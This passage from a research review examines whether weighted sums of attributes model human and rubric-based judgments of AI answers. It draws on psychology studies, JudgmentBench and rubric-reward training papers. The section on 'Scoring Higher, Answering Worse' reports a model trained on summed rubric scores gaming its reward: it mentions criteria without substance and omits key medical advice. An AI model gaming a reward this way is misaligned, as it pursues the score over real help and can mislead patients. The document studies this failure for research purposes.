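Some verdicts are also harder to predict than others. RewardBench is a curated test in which every pair has an agreed winner, whereas HUMAINE deliberately pairs models of similar strength. The HelpSteer figure comes from the same ratings that the researchers used for fitting, and Li, Zhou and colleagues' figure may too. In HelpSteer and in the last row, the same person gave both the attribute scores and the verdict, so a halo effect could raise both figures.

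### What a gap between two models can mean

A black-box model, such as a reward model that reads the whole answer, can use any quality of the text and combine qualities in any way. If it predicts judgments better than an additive model, one possible reason is that the attributes interact. The list of attributes may also leave out something people care about, such as humour, or the attribute scores may be noisy, for instance because GPT-4 missed an error that the voter noticed.

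Disagreement between annotators can also shrink or widen the gap. If 40% of votes are random, neither model can predict them, and a 10-point difference on the remaining votes shrinks to 6 points overall. The gap can widen if, for example, programmers like short answers and students like long ones. A model that reads the prompt can guess which kind of person wrote it, while a single weight on length averages the two groups' preferences.

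To isolate the effect of interactions between attributes, researchers have to give the same attribute scores to an additive model and a flexible one, such as a random forest. Both models then lack the same attributes and are subject to the same disagreement among raters.

When an additive model is compared with a flexible one, the additive model should be allowed to fit a curve to each attribute, because the flexible model can learn curves as well as interactions. Otherwise, a preference for medium-length answers would count as evidence against adding attribute scores, even though a curve for length could capture it.

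Noise in the scores can also hide an interaction. Suppose 70% of the variance in each of two attribute scores is real and the rest is random error. If the attributes are independent and the researcher subtracts the average from each score, only 49% of the variance in the product of the scores is real. A flexible model may then gain little accuracy from an interaction that matters a good deal to people.

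### Tests that use the same scores

None of the seven cases seems to report this comparison. ArmoRM's developers could have made a similar one by fitting fixed weights to the same 19 ratings, but did not. Hou and colleagues tested whether a product term for citations and length was statistically significant, not how much it improved prediction. On PRISM, Chen and colleagues' more flexible model was 1.11 points more accurate than their linear one, but that gain could reflect both curved effects and interactions.

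Lai and colleagues did make the comparison in their study of which emails people want an AI to draft. All the models in this table used the same four attributes and predicted the same 750 choices.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the more common choice | 55.2% |
| Logistic regression | 58.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 60.0% |
| Neural network | 60.3% |
| Random forest | 60.5% |
| Sum with four equal weights | 58.9% |
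| Sum with weights based on people's choices | 61.3% |

The random forest beat logistic regression by 2.5 points, or about 19 choices. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the choices, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.2 points, so the forest may have picked up a modest interaction between attributes. Each attribute had only two levels, so a curved effect is an unlikely explanation.

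But the most accurate model in the table is a weighted sum. Its weights apparently came from the same choices it predicted, which gives it an advantage over the models tested on held-out choices. A sum whose weights came from people's own rankings of the four attributes was right only 57.7% of the time, 3.6 points less than the first sum. That gap is larger than the forest's lead over logistic regression, so the way researchers set the weights still seems to matter at least as much here as any interaction. Every model was within about six points of the simplest guess, so any effect of an interaction would also be hard to see.

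### When the wrong model fits better

Psychologists made comparisons like this decades earlier. Their judges often saw only a set of numbers, so the researchers knew exactly what information each judge had. In 1971 Goldberg modeled the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For every clinician, a weighted sum of the scores correlated better with the judgments than a model that multiplied them. But when Einhorn had 37 people rank hypothetical jobs that same year, the multiplicative model did better for 32 of them.

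Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, describes both studies and shows that such a contest can pick the wrong winner. He invented two sets of ratings without any errors in them. The first follows the formula

$$Y = 30 + (X_1 - 6)(4 - X_2)$$

where $X_1$ runs from 1 to 8 and $X_2$ from 1 to 3. The attributes multiply, and the effect of $X_2$ even reverses. Raising it from 1 to 3 adds 10 points when $X_1$ is 1 and takes away 4 when $X_1$ is 8. Yet a weighted sum has a correlation of 0.930 with these ratings, and the standard multiplicative model only 0.899. The multiplicative model does worse because it assumes that each scale's zero is the true zero. In this formula, the effects vanish at $X_1 = 6$ and $X_2 = 4$ instead.

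Birnbaum's second set is perfectly additive:

$$Y = 14 + \log_2 X_1 + \log_2 X_2$$

Suppose people rate items on two attributes, and each doubling of one attribute adds one point to the rating, whatever the level of the other. With attribute values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a weighted sum of the raw values has a correlation of 0.933 with the ratings, while a multiplicative model reaches 0.998. A researcher who relied on these correlations would conclude that people multiply the attributes, even though each attribute adds to the rating separately.

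Each doubling of an answer's word count could easily add the same amount to its appeal. A regression on raw word counts would then fit badly, and a more flexible model might seem to reveal an interaction between attributes even though people are only adding up their separate effects.

Birnbaum recommends plotting the ratings against one attribute, with a separate line for each level of the other. If people add the two attributes together, the lines are parallel, even if they are curved. The plot works best when the data include every combination of levels.

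A weighted sum can outperform one alternative without being the right model. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed a well-known set of clinicians' judgments based on the same kind of questionnaire. Models that included the scatter of a patient's scores (how widely they varied within one profile) fitted better than the linear model, and the judgments departed from linearity in systematic ways.

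### Predicting a judgment without describing it

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, introduced the term "paramorphic" for a model that reproduces judgments without describing how people reach them. For example, a weighted sum can simulate a clinician's judgments even if the clinician doesn't calculate one. Cao and colleagues similarly treated their fitted weights for LLM judges as a description of behaviour only.

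A weighted sum can predict people's overall judgments well without describing how they make them. Suppose, for example, that people value a response at 1 if it is both correct and clear, and at 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the four combinations of correct or incorrect and clear or unclear are equally common.

| Response | Value to people | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 0.75 |
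| Correct but unclear | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong but clear | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong and unclear | 0 | −0.25 |

The best additive fit starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each attribute. It misses every value by 0.25, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the four values is 3/16, which means that the fit explains

$$1 - \frac{1/16}{3/16} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of the variance. Its rankings look even better. People have a preference only when exactly one of the two responses is both correct and clear, and the sum gives that response the higher score every time. It therefore predicts every decided comparison correctly, though nobody in the example adds anything.

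People are indifferent in five eighths of random pairs. If they choose at random in those cases, the sum is about 69% accurate, and a model that used the real rule would do no better. The sum's error shows up only when one response has one of the two qualities and the other has neither, which happens in a quarter of random pairs. The sum predicts that people will prefer the response with one quality, but they split evenly.

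The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to how badly a weighted sum misdescribes people's judgments. In the earlier example with correctness and length, the sum explained 80% of the variance even though length had opposite effects on judgments of correct and wrong answers.

In a 1961 experiment, Yntema and Torgerson gave ellipses values based on size, shape and greyness, using the formula $ij + jk + ik$, in which every term is a product of two attributes. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a plain sum of the three attributes had a correlation of 0.97 with those values. He explains that sums work well when more of an attribute is always better (or always worse), whatever the levels of the others. The formula meets this condition because the levels of the other attributes change how much an attribute adds to the value,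 but not whether it raises it.

### Why the weights hardly matter

Dawes and Corrigan had reviewed that experiment and four other studies in 1974. They replaced the usual fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the correct sign for each attribute, and repeated this 10,000 times for each study. The table shows the correlations with the real outcome that Dawes reports for three of the studies.

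| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge, and equal weights beat fitted ones in two of the three studies. These models predicted outcomes rather than people's opinions, but the same arithmetic applies to opinions. The sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80 if the two attributes are uncorrelated, and 0.93 if the attributes have a correlation of 0.5. Models that weight the attributes very differently can therefore predict the verdicts about equally well, as with the HelpSteer2 ratings.

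Dawes also gives a rule of thumb that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per attribute to beat equal weights on new data. Li, Zhou and colleagues had about 14 votes per attribute in a typical scenario. Their prior makes the weights more stable than ordinary regression would, but equal weights with the right signs might still have predicted the votes about as well as the fitted weights did.

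This robustness depends on getting the signs of the weights right. Most people would agree that a good student record predicts better grades, but it's much less obvious whether a longer or more cautious AI answer is better.

### JudgmentBench: rubrics against direct comparisons

A rubric lists criteria, each worth a number of points, and its total score is a weighted sum whose weights someone chose in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether lawyers recognise better legal work more reliably by filling in a rubric or by comparing two documents directly.

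The researchers took 30 tasks, such as drafting a reply to a legal argument, from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote documents at three levels of quality, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. Because the researchers set the quality levels, they could check each method against a standard independent of both.

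The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Each lawyer scored three documents with the rubric on one task and compared three documents in pairs on the next. No lawyer saw the same task under both methods.

| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
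| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The difference between 54.2% and 66.9% has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rank correlations look much further apart because pooling amplifies a small advantage. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the lawyers err independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics little, and their average scores put two quality levels in the right order in only 53–60% of tasks.

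Length confounds the result, because the higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who preferred longer documents would have chosen the higher-quality one almost every time. Yang and colleagues had 12 lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the higher-quality one. The higher-quality document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

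If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. If that share holds across all the comparisons, accuracy would be about 56% for documents of equal length, barely higher than the rubrics' accuracy. The confidence interval for length's share implies an accuracy between about 51% and 60%. Longer legal analysis may also be better analysis, and the rewritten documents may have changed in quality as well as length. The lawyers did not score the rewritten documents with the rubrics, and the rubrics' results might have changed too.

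The comparison also changes two things at once, because lawyers using the rubric score parts of quality separately and score one document at a time instead of comparing two. People may find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Overall ratings of single documents would show how much of the difference comes from breaking quality into parts.

These particular rubrics caused some of the problem. When the researchers compared documents of different quality on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better document scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one (14.1% against 10.5% of all comparisons between excellent and intermediate documents).

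Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 fill in the rubrics. The points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 10.3 for excellent ones, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, which cancelled the gain. Without the deductions, its average scores put excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Different weights on the same criteria could clearly improve the sum, at least for GPT-5.4. Removing deductions raised the lawyers' figure only from 57% to 63%.

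Even the direct comparisons reveal little about what the lawyers valued. A model that used only surface features that can be measured without legal knowledge, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings, predicted their choices with a held-out AUC of 0.67, about the average for WIMHF's features.

### Adding rubric items or weighing them together

Developers also use rubrics to train language models, with an LLM judge deciding whether each answer meets the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each item separately and a program computes

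$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. An essential criterion has a weight $w_j$ of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions with each kind of reward. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. In another test, they removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional. The trained model scored 38.8% on a set of medical conversations without the labels and 37.2% with them, which fits Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little.

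*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when a model trains on the weighted sum for too long. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used an LLM judge to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

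| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When trained with the weighted sum as its reward, the model met more criteria but gave less appropriate answers. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The other two rewards used the same wording and led to better results on both measures, but the answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's.

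The example with correctness and clarity shows how a sum can predict well and still be a bad training target. Suppose a model can easily learn to write clearly but has difficulty giving correct answers. Its score under the sum rises by 0.5 when it becomes clear, although people place no value on a clear wrong answer. This error matters little among ordinary responses, but training produces more and more of the responses that the sum overrates.

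The researchers found the same weakness in the medical rubrics before any training, by editing the model's answers and measuring how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore omit that advice without losing reward overall if it mentions enough other things.

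How well summing works depends on the subject. In dialogue, rating the whole list of criteria again worked better than summing the separate scores. In science, grouping or jointly rating the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while rewriting them recovered 7.5. In creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points even with summed scores.

Neither study completely isolates the effect of addition, because a judge that reads several criteria together may also assess each one differently. A cleaner test would collect one set of verdicts on the separate criteria and combine them using different formulas.

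### What rubrics do well

These results are mostly about how to combine criteria, but having criteria at all also seems to help. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on 1–10 ratings from a judge without a rubric and another on ratings from a judge with one. The first model scored 23.9% on the medical conversations and the second scored 35.9%. Part of that gain came from reference answers the rubric writer had seen, since the score was 32.0% when the rubrics were written without them.

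Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered one, and small judges gained the most. But one generic list for all prompts worked less well than criteria written for each question, which is some evidence against relying on a short fixed list of attributes.

Even a plain sum can be useful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, summed rubric scores raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven tests of writing, dialogue, medicine and science from 39.2 to 45.6, although they made its medical answers worse. The paper's own method, which rewrites the criteria into groups and adds conditions for failure, reached 46.9, so the plain sum achieved most of the improvement.

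A rubric also records where an answer succeeded and failed. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a direct preference doesn't give developers that detail. A lawyer who needs to know whether a document cites the right clause will learn more from one rubric item that checks the citation than from many overall preference votes.

An older argument for scoring attributes separately is that people may notice the right things but combine them badly. Dawes describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. It is hard to know whether people who judge AI answers also combine features badly, because most answers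 have no later outcome, like survival, to check the judgment against.
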